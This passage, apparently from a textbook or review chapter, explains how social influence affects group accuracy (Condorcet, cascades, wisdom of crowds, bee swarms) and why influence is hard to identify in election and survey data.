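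This is because two voters added to a group of odd size correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one. They change the result only if one alternative leads by a single vote and both new voters choose the other. One-vote leads for A and for B occur in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. The new voters both choose A with probability 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.16. The ratio of corrections to new errors is therefore 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 to 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. If p is below 1/2, larger groups do worse by the same argument.

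The theorem assumes that voters choose independently. If 21 of the 101 voters follow the same newspaper, which is also right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 71%. If 41 of them do, it falls to 60%, no better than the newspaper alone.

Influence creates the same kind of dependence, but how much information it destroys varies with the response function. Suppose all 101 agents start with independent choices and then influence one another on a complete network until they reach consensus:

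| How the group decides | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| One agent decides alone | 0.60 |
| Agents copy one random agent until consensus | 0.60 |
| Agents conform with f = 2 until consensus | 0.92 |
| Agents vote before seeing any choices | 0.98 |

If agents copy each other at random, a large group loses the whole advantage of its size, because the final choice comes from one random agent. The group keeps most of that advantage if agents conform, since an initial majority usually wins.

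### Repeated majority following

Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, ask when a vote stays reliable if people first discuss the question. Each agent starts with an independent choice that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In every round, all agents adopt the majority choice among their neighbours, and the population votes after some number of rounds.

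Mossel and colleagues sort agents into social types. Two agents have the same type if we could not tell them apart in an unlabelled drawing of the network. Everyone on a ring has the same type, while the centre of a star has a type of its own. They prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 1 as the smallest type grows, however many rounds of discussion come first. However, they can show only that the probability of error after discussion shrinks like an inverse power of the smallest type's size, whereas without discussion it shrinks exponentially with the number of voters.

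The proof starts from p = 1/2, where symmetry makes the vote right half the time. Accuracy rises with p at a rate equal to the sum of all agents' probabilities of being decisive, where an agent is decisive if changing its initial choice would change the result. By a known theorem, this sum must be large if no single agent is often decisive. In a network where every type has many members, an agent can be decisive only as often as its many counterparts, so accuracy rises steeply as soon as p exceeds 1/2.

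A type with only a few members can lead the majority to the wrong alternative. In a version of the paper's example, everyone starts out right with probability 2/3. Three leaders are linked to everyone else, and the rest of the population forms separate circles of four friends. Each friend therefore sees seven choices, counting her own. If all three leaders start out wrong, one mistaken friend is enough to give the wrong alternative a majority of four to three, and the whole circle adopts it. About 80% of circles contain at least one such friend. The leaders switch to the right alternative at first, because most friends started out right, but the circles that are now wrong stay wrong because their four members outnumber the three leaders. In the next round the leaders see a wrong majority and switch back for good. This happens with probability (1/3)³, or 3.7%, even in a population of millions,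 whose vote would almost never be wrong without discussion.

Discussion still helps each friend individually. After one round, she holds the majority view of seven independent choices, so her chance of being right rises from 67% to 83%. Mossel and colleagues prove that, under rules like this one, no agent becomes less likely to be right than at the start. The vote gets worse because the friends now tend to make mistakes together.

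Eli Berger gave a more extreme construction, in which at most 18 agents can determine the final choice of a network of any size if they all start with the same choice. If each agent independently has probability p = 0.6 of starting with the better alternative, the chance that all 18 start out wrong is only about 1 in 15 million. They are much more likely to all start out wrong if they share a source, or if someone can bribe them.

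Even when a majority chooses the better alternative, A, many agents can keep choosing the other one. On a large ring where agents follow the majority of themselves and their two neighbours, the share choosing A rises only from 60% to 66%, because two adjacent agents who agree never change again. Complete agreement on A requires a large enough initial lead and a network without clusters that are poorly connected to the rest (an expander).

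### Information cascades

In these models everyone first chooses independently, so the information is at least present in the first round. If people instead choose one after another, most of it may never become visible. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this problem in 1992 and called the result an information cascade.

Suppose each person has a private clue that is right with probability 0.6 and sees all earlier choices. The first person follows her clue. The second also follows his, since the evidence is balanced if the two clues conflict. If both chose B, the third person should choose B even if her own clue favours A, because two clues outweigh one. Later people therefore can't infer her clue from her choice, so the fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position.

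The first two people agree on A with probability 0.36 and on B with probability 0.16. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The cascade therefore settles on A with probability 0.36/0.52, or 69%, whether the group has ten people or ten million. On average, only about the first four people's clues affect the outcome.

Joining a cascade is reasonable for each later person, because it makes her right 69% of the time instead of the 60% she would manage with her private clue alone. But her choice then doesn't reveal her clue to the people after her. A simple remedy is to have some people choose privately first and then show their choices to the rest. If 21 people do this, their majority is right 83% of the time. Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence supports them. A public test slightly more accurate than a private clue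 would make people with contrary clues leave the cascade.

### Estimating numbers together

Experiments with numerical estimates have produced apparently conflicting results about influence. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students, in groups of 12, factual questions on topics such as geography and crime statistics. The students gave five successive estimates for each question. Between estimates, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and some saw neither. Seeing either the average or all the answers made the estimates more alike and the students more confident, but did not make the group's average more accurate.

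A loss of diversity doesn't by itself make the average worse. For any group,

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true answer is 80 and three people guess 40, 60 and 110. The squared error of their average, 70, is 100, which equals their mean squared error (967) minus the variance of their guesses (867). If each person moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 55, 65 and 90, and the mean squared error falls to 317 and the variance to 217. Each guess is now more accurate, but the average is still 70. After two more such moves, the guesses are about 66, 69 and 75, and the true answer lies outside their range. An outsider who took the narrow range as a sign of accuracy would be misled, which is the more serious problem that Lorenz and colleagues identified.

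Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a more favourable result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities, such as the number of sweets in a jar, and revised their answers twice. In decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In centralised networks, one person was linked to everyone else. Estimates became more alike in both kinds of network, and in the decentralised ones the group's average also became more accurate. In the centralised networks, the average tended to move towards the central person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate.

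Becker and colleagues found that the average can improve if more accurate people revise less. Suppose the person who guessed 40 moves 80% of the way to the average of 70, the person at 110 moves 50%, and the person at 60, who is closest to the truth, moves only 20%. The guesses become 64, 90 and 62, and the average rises from 70 to 72.

Centralisation cannot explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no such improvement, since their students saw either everyone's answers or an average that included everyone. Part of the explanation may be that a modest improvement is hard to detect with only 12 groups, especially on questions where a few people guess wildly. The accurate students may also have been less aware of their accuracy, and so no more resistant to influence than the others.

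Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a centralised network depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 60, 80, 100, 120 and 1,140. The average is 300, which is further from the truth than four of the five guesses. A group that follows one random person would therefore usually do better than a group that takes the average, although it would usually do worse if the errors were balanced.

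If most people err in the same direction, influence pulls their estimates together around a wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes correcting this by giving more weight to people who change their estimates little after seeing others'. That works only if those who resist are better informed and not just stubborn.

### Songs in separate worlds

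We normally see a product released only once, so we can't tell whether a popular one would have succeeded again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times in parallel. They let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

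The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who chose independently. In all eight worlds where listeners could influence one another, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among independent listeners, and songs' shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

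Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw download counts also saw the songs in a single column, with the most popular at the top. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the second run. This fits the idea that stronger influence makes success less predictable, but part of the difference may have come from people trying the songs at the top of the list.

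The result resembles an information cascade, but listeners could hear each song before deciding, so they never had to ignore their own taste. That may be why the best songs did well in most worlds. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so the least downloaded seemed the most successful. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered.

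These experiments concern taste, so they have no correct answer, unlike a jury's decision. They show how far influence can move a group from what its members would have chosen alone. That shift leaves the members worse off only if their independent choices better reflect what they enjoy.

### How many followers a group can carry

Suppose some people evaluate the alternatives themselves and others only follow. Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, ask how many followers, or social learners, a group can have before the worse alternative can win. Let s be the proportion of social learners, and let m be the merit of A, defined as the proportion of people who would choose A after evaluating it fully on their own. Once the shares stop changing,

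x = s · p(x) + (1 − s) · m

If the alternatives have equal merit (m = 1/2), an even split becomes unstable when s, the share of social learners, exceeds 1 divided by the slope of p(x) at x = 1/2. For the power formula this slope is f, so the threshold is 1/f. The threshold is 50% for f = 2, and it would be 38% for f = 2.61, the average that Dvorak and Fischbacher estimated for factual questions.

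When A is better, the group can carry more social learners. With m = 0.6 and f = 2, the threshold is about 67%:

| Social learners | Final share choosing A |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 91% or 14%, depending on the start |

Social learners therefore help A as long as their share does not exceed the threshold, because they amplify the majority that the others create. Above the threshold, they can also preserve a majority for B. With 80% social learners, this happens if A's initial share is below about 47%. Once the group has settled on B, it keeps choosing B until A becomes so much better that 88% of people would choose A on their own.

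If social learners copy proportionally, the equation gives x = m for any s below 1, so the threshold disappears. Yang and colleagues conclude that the better alternative always wins a majority when social learners respond proportionally or more weakly. They also tested a case in which supporters of the worse alternative are more stubborn. The worse alternative then wins when there are few social learners, but adding more gives the better alternative a chance.

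Jędrzejewski and Hernández (2023), in *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies*, show that if the social response treats both alternatives alike, only the average tendency to follow matters. It then makes no difference whether 80% of people always follow or everyone follows 80% of the time. The reason is the one given earlier for agents who follow either of two rules.

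In *Collective performance induced by social and individual learning in any population structure*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a model in which social learning lowers the share of people choosing the better alternative. A majority still chooses it on any network, however much people rely on social learning. In Liu and Chen's model, by contrast, social influence can raise the share choosing an inferior alternative above one half.

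The strength of the response is one likely reason that Li and colleagues' result differs from Yang and colleagues'. Li and colleagues derive their result by tracing choices back along random walks that merge, which suits responses close to proportional copying. Yang and colleagues' equation gives a similar pattern when the response is weaker than proportional. For example, with f = 0.5, m = 0.6 and 50% social learners, 57% choose A, fewer than without social learners but still a majority.

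Another reason is that Li and colleagues calculate an average share. In a finite population that follows Yang and colleagues' rule, chance eventually moves the share back and forth between 14% and 91%. The share spends more time near 91% because A has more merit, so the long-run average can exceed one half. But a large population that starts near 14% may stay there indefinitely.

Agents can also see too many others to decide well. In *Collective decision-making under changing social environments among agents adapted to sparse connectivity* (2021), more connections improve decisions only up to a number proportional to the square root of the group's size. Beyond that number, agents go wrong because they treat the choices they see as independent evidence when many are copies. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) reports simulations of agents that learn by trial and error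 and gain from agreeing with others. On two social media networks, accuracy dropped sharply once conformity passed a threshold. On a small network of Hadza hunter-gatherers, conformity helped agents make more correct guesses midway through the task.

Requiring some social support before acting on new information can help a group learn which alternative is better. In *Threshold learning dynamics in social networks* (2010), agents repeatedly receive signals about which action is better, and act on a signal only if enough of their neighbours already take that action. The population stays in its early state if the required support is too high, and agents keep switching if it is too low. At levels in between, the whole population learns the better action.

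### Influence weighted by quality

Honeybees show how a group can rely heavily on influence and still choose well. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and return to advertise them with dances that last longer for better sites. Other scouts follow a dance they happen to come across, inspect the site themselves and then dance according to their own assessment. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm moves there.

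Suppose scouts dance 1.5 times as long for A as for B. If a share x of the scouts supports A, a bee looking for a dance finds one for A with odds of 1.5 · x/(1 − x). This is the power formula with f = 1 and a private advantage of 0.41 for A. The response curve lies above the diagonal at every share between 0 and 1, so A's share grows even if it starts small. It takes about 11 rounds to rise from 10% to 90%.

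Chance affects the outcome only at the start, while A has few supporters. Whatever A's share, its number of supporters is 1.5 times as likely to rise as to fall, so n initial supporters in a large swarm win with probability 1 − (1/1.5)ⁿ. A single scout wins a third of the time, and ten win 98% of the time. Under random copying, ten supporters among 100 would win only 10% of the time. If the bees conformed with f = 2 and had the same preference for A, A would lose from any share below 40%.

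This matters because the best site may be hard to find. *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* (2024) calls a decision asymmetric if the alternatives differ in their benefits, their costs or both. A good site far from the swarm has a high cost because it is hard to reach, so few scouts may know about it at first.

The inspections also preserve some of the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. A scout that overrates a poor site can recruit others to inspect it, but the recruits dance only briefly if they judge it poor, so the error tends to die out. In a cascade, by contrast, followers add no judgement of their own.

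On an island with few natural nest sites, Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered each of five swarms one large nest box and four that were too small to be ideal. Four of the swarms chose the large box. Five swarms are too few to estimate an error rate, but swarms choosing at random would do this well less than 1% of the time.

When two sites are equally good, weighting by quality favors neither, and random copying would take a long time to produce agreement. Bees can break the tie with another signal. Scouts from one site butt their heads against bees dancing for the other, which makes those dancers more likely to stop. The larger group of scouts gives more of these signals, so a small lead can grow until the swarm agrees.

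## What observed shares reveal about influence

Election results show only how many people chose each alternative, and very different processes can produce the same numbers. Biologists who film a bee swarm, by contrast, can see which scout followed which dance.

### Copying or different preferences

In a hypothetical country with many towns of 10,000 voters each, the voters in every town copy one another at random and occasionally copy one of 60 agents committed to A or 40 committed to B. In the long run, the share of voters who prefer A averages 60% and varies between towns with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points.

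In a second country, nobody influences anybody. Each town has its own leaning, which is the probability that a resident prefers A, and the leanings differ because some towns are older, richer or more religious than others. If the leanings follow a Beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, the towns' results have exactly the same distribution as in the first country. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) derives this equivalence for any number of voters and committed agents.

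We can check this in a town with two voters and one committed agent on each side. If the voters copy, zero, one and two votes for A are equally likely, as we saw for any population with one committed agent per side. Now suppose the two voters choose independently, each picking A with probability p, where the town's p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both choose A with probability p², which averages 1/3. Both choose B with the same average probability, which leaves 1/3 for a split, so the three outcomes are equally likely, just as they are under copying.

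No amount of data from a single election could distinguish the two countries. Repeated elections would help, because a town's share drifts when voters copy one another. A town at 65% would on average move halfway to 60% in about 70 rounds, while a town with a fixed leaning of 65% would stay there. But leanings can also change as people age or industries close, so a drifting share doesn't prove that voters copy.

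### The reflection problem

Many researchers try to detect influence by asking whether people are more likely to do something when it is common in their group. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, explains why this often fails. The group's average behaviour reflects the behaviour of its members, so whatever causes the members to act also moves the average. Manski calls this the reflection problem.

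Manski's example is dropping out of high school. Here are invented dropout rates for two schools, one where 10% of the students are poor and one where 30% are:

| | School with 10% poor students | School with 30% poor students |
|---|---|---|
| Students who are not poor | 2% | 6% |
| Poor students | 22% | 26% |
| All students | 4% | 12% |

Poverty adds 20 percentage points to a student's risk of dropping out in both schools. But students who are not poor also drop out more often in the second school. Students may influence one another, so that each student's risk includes half of the school's overall dropout rate. Or schools with more poor students may have less experienced teachers, which adds a fifth of the proportion of poor students to everyone's risk. Either effect would add 2 points to each student's risk in the first school and 6 in the second.

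Manski calls the influence of a group's behaviour an endogenous effect and the influence of its characteristics an exogenous effect. The difference matters for policy. If tutoring cuts every student's own risk of dropping out by 1 percentage point, the dropout rate falls by 1 point when the effect is exogenous. When it is endogenous, the rate falls by 2 points, because each student who stays also encourages others to stay.

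Even if we rule out exogenous effects and unmeasured differences between groups, we may not be able to measure influence. Manski considers the model

y = βȳ + γz + u

where y is a person's behaviour, ȳ is the average behaviour in the group, z is a personal characteristic, u covers everything else, and β is the strength of influence. Averaging over the group gives ȳ = γz̄/(1 − β), where z̄ is the group's average characteristic. If everyone in a group has the same z, then y also averages γz/(1 − β), and a strong influence with a small γ fits as well as no influence with a larger one. If z̄ is the same in every group, ȳ doesn't vary either, so there is nothing to compare. The data can reveal β only between these extremes, as in the two schools, where poverty varies both within schools and between them.

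All this assumes the researcher knows which people form a group. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell from the data whether influence exists. Manski imagines a researcher who observes students' ability and ethnicity and guesses that students imitate others who match them on both. The guess will always seem to fit, since the average achievement of students with a given ability and ethnicity is by definition the best prediction for a student with those characteristics.

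### Similar friends and shared surroundings

Even with data on who knows whom, it can be hard to tell influence from other reasons friends act alike. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. But the two might also have become friends because both like thrills, or they might both be standing on a bridge that is about to collapse.

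Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, can look like influence. Suppose half the population are thrill-seekers, who choose A 80% of the time, and the rest choose A 20% of the time. Friends are always of the same type, and nobody influences anybody. If Joey chose A last year, he is probably a thrill-seeker, so his friend Ian probably is too, and Ian chooses A this year with probability 0.68. If Joey chose B, the probability is 0.32.

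Taking Ian's own past into account doesn't solve the problem. Among people who chose A last year, 76% of those whose friend also chose A will choose it again, compared with 50% of those whose friend chose B. The friend's choice still provides information about Ian's type beyond what his own choice provides. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both friendships and choices, observation cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions.

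In a well-known study of obesity, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler tried to separate influence from similarity by looking at pairs in which one person named the other as a friend but not the reverse. Influence should then run mainly from the person named to the person who named them, whereas similarity seems to be the same in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas reject this approach because they simulated a network without any influence and still found a difference between the two directions. This difference can arise if the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, and if the trait affects behaviour differently in different parts of the network.

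Friends also tend to live in the same places. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats these shared surroundings as a problem separate from homophily. A new fast-food restaurant, for example, could make several friends gain weight at once.

Influence can also be mistaken for an effect of background. If people mostly know others of similar background, a choice that spreads by imitation may become common among people of one background and rare among those of another. Shalizi and Thomas show by simulation that background can then predict people's choices well even though it has no effect on those choices.

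### Patterns in election results

Opinions are hard to measure, so data on them are scarce. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2022) describes elections and the polls before them as a notable exception. Researchers have therefore often used election results to test models of influence.

Braha and de Aguiar (2016), in *Voting Contagion*, try to measure influence from how much county results differ within a state. Their index divides the variance of the counties' shares by the variance we would expect if all voters in the state had the same leaning and chose independently. In US presidential elections from 1920 to 2012, the index rose abruptly from low to high, which they interpret as a rise in social contagion.

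That interpretation assumes that the same outside influences affect every county in a state. The index is 100 in both imaginary countries, although voters in the second never influence one another. A rise in the index could therefore also mean that residents' private preferences now differ more between counties, for instance because people have moved to places where others share their politics.

In *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013) tested whether copying could reproduce several patterns in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. County vote shares roughly followed a bell curve, and their standard deviation stayed near 11 percentage points even as the national result changed. Nearby counties voted alike, and the correlation between counties' shares fell by about the same amount each time the distance between them doubled.

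In one model, each agent copies a random person, from its home county half the time and from the county where it works the other half. The commuting flows come from census data. Random noise represents the media and all other influences. Enough noise keeps the differences between counties from shrinking, but too much makes nearby counties stop resembling one another.

The researchers set the noise so that the spread of shares matched the real one. The model then reproduced the shape of the distribution, its stability over time and the decline of correlation with distance, although they had not adjusted it to fit the correlations. Matching these other patterns is better evidence than matching the spread alone, since a model could easily have failed to reproduce them. Removing long commutes made the fit worse.

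They also started the model from the 2000 results and compared its predictions with the 2004 results. In 80% of counties, the predicted gap between the county and the national average was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the actual gap. For congressional districts, the range was 0.9 to 1.1. But places that lean one way usually do so again four years later, so the 2000 results alone might have predicted 2004 about as well. The model isn't meant to predict who wins.

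Mori and colleagues point out that the noise can push a county's share below 0% or above 100%, which is a technical flaw. They also analysed ten presidential elections in 3,105 counties, removing the national swing and splitting each county's result into a lasting average and a fluctuation around it. The fluctuations had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Their correlation between neighbouring counties was 0.83, higher than that of the lasting averages.

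An older explanation of why nearby places vote alike is a "cultural field" of stable local features that change gradually from place to place. Mori and colleagues argue that such features can explain the lasting averages of vote shares but not why the shares of neighbouring places fluctuate together, which they attribute to influence between those places. However, a candidate popular in one region, or a drought that hurts its farmers, would also shift vote shares in neighbouring counties together, even if voters did not influence one another.

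*Compartmental voter model* (Kononovicius, 2019) reproduces the distribution of vote shares with agents who never change their minds. They only move between districts, and they are more likely to move to one where many people of their own type already live. The rates at which a district gains and loses supporters of a party have the same form as in the noisy voter model, with moving in place of copying.

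This model fitted party shares at 89 polling stations in Vilnius in Lithuania's 1992 election. It also fitted the distribution of ethnic groups across London, and people don't copy their neighbours' ethnicity. But the evidence for moving is no stronger than the evidence for copying, because Kononovicius chose data in which the groups were clearly segregated and adjusted the parameters to each case. The model's districts also have no location, so it can't reproduce the effect of distance that Fernández-Gracia and colleagues found.

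Winning margins are even less informative about influence. In *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024) model constituencies with three candidates of random popularity and voters who choose independently. The predicted distribution of margins, relative to turnout and scaled by their average, closely matched results from 32 countries. Elections in Ethiopia and Belarus deviated strongly, which Pal and colleagues treat as a possible sign of fraud. Influence therefore isn't necessary to produce these margins, but it may still have been present, because the candidates' popularity could have spread from person to person before the vote.

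*Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model of elections* (Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner, 2025) models elections in which acquaintances influence each other and two opposing campaigns each reach their own part of the electorate. As in Brock and Durlauf's model, strong social influence allows two stable outcomes, so over a certain range of spending, the incumbent can keep a majority even if the challenger spends more.

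Korbel and colleagues compared this model with a version that has no such range, using 6,357 US House races between 1980 and 2020. The model with the range predicted winners better, by a small but statistically significant margin. The margin was small because incumbents usually outspend their challengers, and both versions then predict the same winner. Incumbents who win with less money may do so because they are better known or more experienced, so the improvement is weak evidence that voters influenced one another.

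### Predicting the next survey

In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) gave several models the same forecasting test. They chose each model's parameters using early waves of a survey, then used the model to predict opinions in a later wave from those in the wave before it.

Two of their four models were the bounded confidence models of Deffuant and of Hegselmann and Krause, in which agents are influenced only by opinions close to their own. The third came from experiments on how people change their opinions. The fourth, by Peter Duggins, includes several psychological traits, such as intolerance, susceptibility to influence and a desire to conform.

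To measure errors, they calculated how far opinions would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. They compared this with the error of a benchmark that always predicts no change:

score = 1 − (model's error)/(error of predicting no change)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast as accurate as the benchmark, which assumes no change, scores 0. If opinions move by 0.3 points between two waves and the model misses by 0.2, it scores 0.33. If it misses by 0.4, it scores −0.33 because its error is larger than the benchmark's.

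The researchers first checked the method on data simulated by the models. For each model, they simulated 100 populations of 1,000 agents over ten waves and used the first five waves to choose the parameters. When opinions had changed enough, the method found parameters that predicted about as well as the true ones. This held for three of the models even with small amounts of added noise. The exception was Duggins's model, which draws new traits for its agents in every run. Even with the true parameters, its predictions were worse than predicting no change in 72% of runs.

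They then turned to the European Social Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their attitudes every two years or so since 2002. From eleven countries with comparable data for all eleven waves, they chose six cases in which opinions had changed relatively strongly:

- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religiousness in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom
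- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland

All four models scored around zero, and none consistently beat the benchmark. The scores were not much worse because calibration had mostly produced parameters that kept agents from influencing one another, so the models largely repeated the previous wave. In some cases calibration reduced the number of meetings almost to zero, and in others it made agents ignore everyone whose opinion differed from their own.

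The Deffuant model shows how this can happen. When two of its agents meet, they move the same distance toward each other, so the population's average never changes. If a scandal makes people across Finland less satisfied with democracy, no choice of parameters can reproduce the fall. Meetings can only bring opinions closer together, so if the real spread stays the same, the forecast is most accurate with no meetings.

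### How much the failure shows

The test is difficult for models of slow change. The researchers required a total movement of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this could be spread over ten intervals between waves, which is only 0.3 points per interval on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey also samples different people each time. With 1,500 respondents per wave and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, chance alone would typically change the average by about 0.1 points, so part of the change the models had to predict was sampling error.

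The survey also doesn't record who influences whom. A model could correctly describe how people respond to their friends and still fail because it connects the wrong people. And because the survey can't show whether the same people held the same opinions in both waves, stable totals can hide a lot of individual change.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that their method favours models that give nearly the same result in every run, and that four models can't represent the whole field. All four treat opinions as positions on a scale, so the test doesn't cover the voter model, majority rules or other models of choice between distinct alternatives.

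Comparing random copying with the benchmark would not be a fair test anyway, because random copying predicts almost no change in the shares of a large, well-mixed population. Among five million people split 60 to 40, one round of copying typically moves the share by only about 0.03 percentage points. Finding no change between two surveys would therefore be equally consistent with random copying and with a population in which nobody influences anybody.

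These limits make the result less general, but it still counts against using the four models for forecasting. The method worked on simulated populations with comparable amounts of change, at least for the more predictable models. If the survey data had closely followed one of those models, that model should have beaten the benchmark.

### Data that can reveal influence

Manski (2000) concludes in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* that economists need clearer questions and better data. He recommends controlled experiments and asking people how they see their interactions with others. In an experiment, the researcher decides at random who sees whose choices, so people who see many others choose A are no more likely to have privately preferred it beforehand than people who see few.

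In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Robert Bond and colleagues tested whether seeing that friends had voted made people more likely to vote. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a reminder to vote, with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 600,000 users saw the reminder without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no reminder. The researchers checked public records for several million users and found that those who saw the pictures were 0.39% more likely to vote than those who saw no reminder. The reminder alone had no detectable effect on turnout.

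Since Facebook assigned users to these groups at random, similarity between friends cannot explain the difference. However, the effect was small and concerned whether people voted, so it doesn't tell us how friends influence the choice between candidates. The experiment also doesn't give a response function, which requires varying how many others people see making a choice, as laboratory studies of conformity do. Starnini and colleagues describe a field experiment that came closer, in which automated accounts on Twitter controlled how many sources exposed users to a hashtag. A threshold model explained adoption of the hashtag better than a model in which each exposure had a separate effect.

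Experiments with separate populations show how influence affects final shares. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned listeners to the parallel worlds of their music market, so differences in private preference cannot explain why songs' shares varied so much between worlds.

When experiments are impossible, the best alternative is a panel that follows the same people and records both their contacts and their choices. It can show whether friends agreed before they met or only afterwards. But similar friends may later change in the same way, so the researcher still has to measure the traits that affect friendships or those that affect choices. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of people adopting an online service, in which Aral and colleagues compared users who were alike on 46 recorded characteristics. Any unrecorded trait could still have led friends to adopt the service together.

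Shalizi and Thomas also mention an approach that measures similarity directly. For a person and their friend, researchers look for a second contact who is as similar to the person as the friend is, but who could not have influenced the person. If the friend's choice predicts the person's choice better than the second contact's does, the difference is presumably due to influence. The method depends on the assumption that the two contacts are equally similar to the person.

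### Models that explain without forecasting

Many modellers would say that Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested for something the models were never meant to do. Deffuant's model shows that people can split into lasting camps even when they only ever move closer to one another. That is a useful discovery about what influence can do, and a failed forecast of Portuguese happiness doesn't refute it. Starnini and colleagues observe that much of the field looks for a few principles that can produce a pattern such as consensus or polarisation.

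A good explanation also need not predict a single outcome. If agents copy at random and 60% start with A, the model predicts that B will win 40% of the time, so a win for B is not evidence against it. Moor-Smith and Carpentras accept this point in principle, noting that a valid model of a fair die gives each number the same probability. But such a model still predicts how often each outcome occurs, and data from many similar groups could show those predictions to be wrong.

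The defence is weaker when someone claims that a mechanism explains a particular set of data. Copying alone could produce the spread of county shares, but so could people moving between counties or differences in private preference. To choose between these explanations, we need a prediction on which they differ, but it doesn't have to be a forecast of the next election. Centola and colleagues, for example, tested for a tipping point without forecasting when any real convention would change.

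Researchers could test models of elections in a similar way. If commuters carry political views between home and work, a new rail line between two counties should make the counties' votes more alike, even among residents who have not moved. If the votes become more alike only because people relocate, those residents should vote as they did before.
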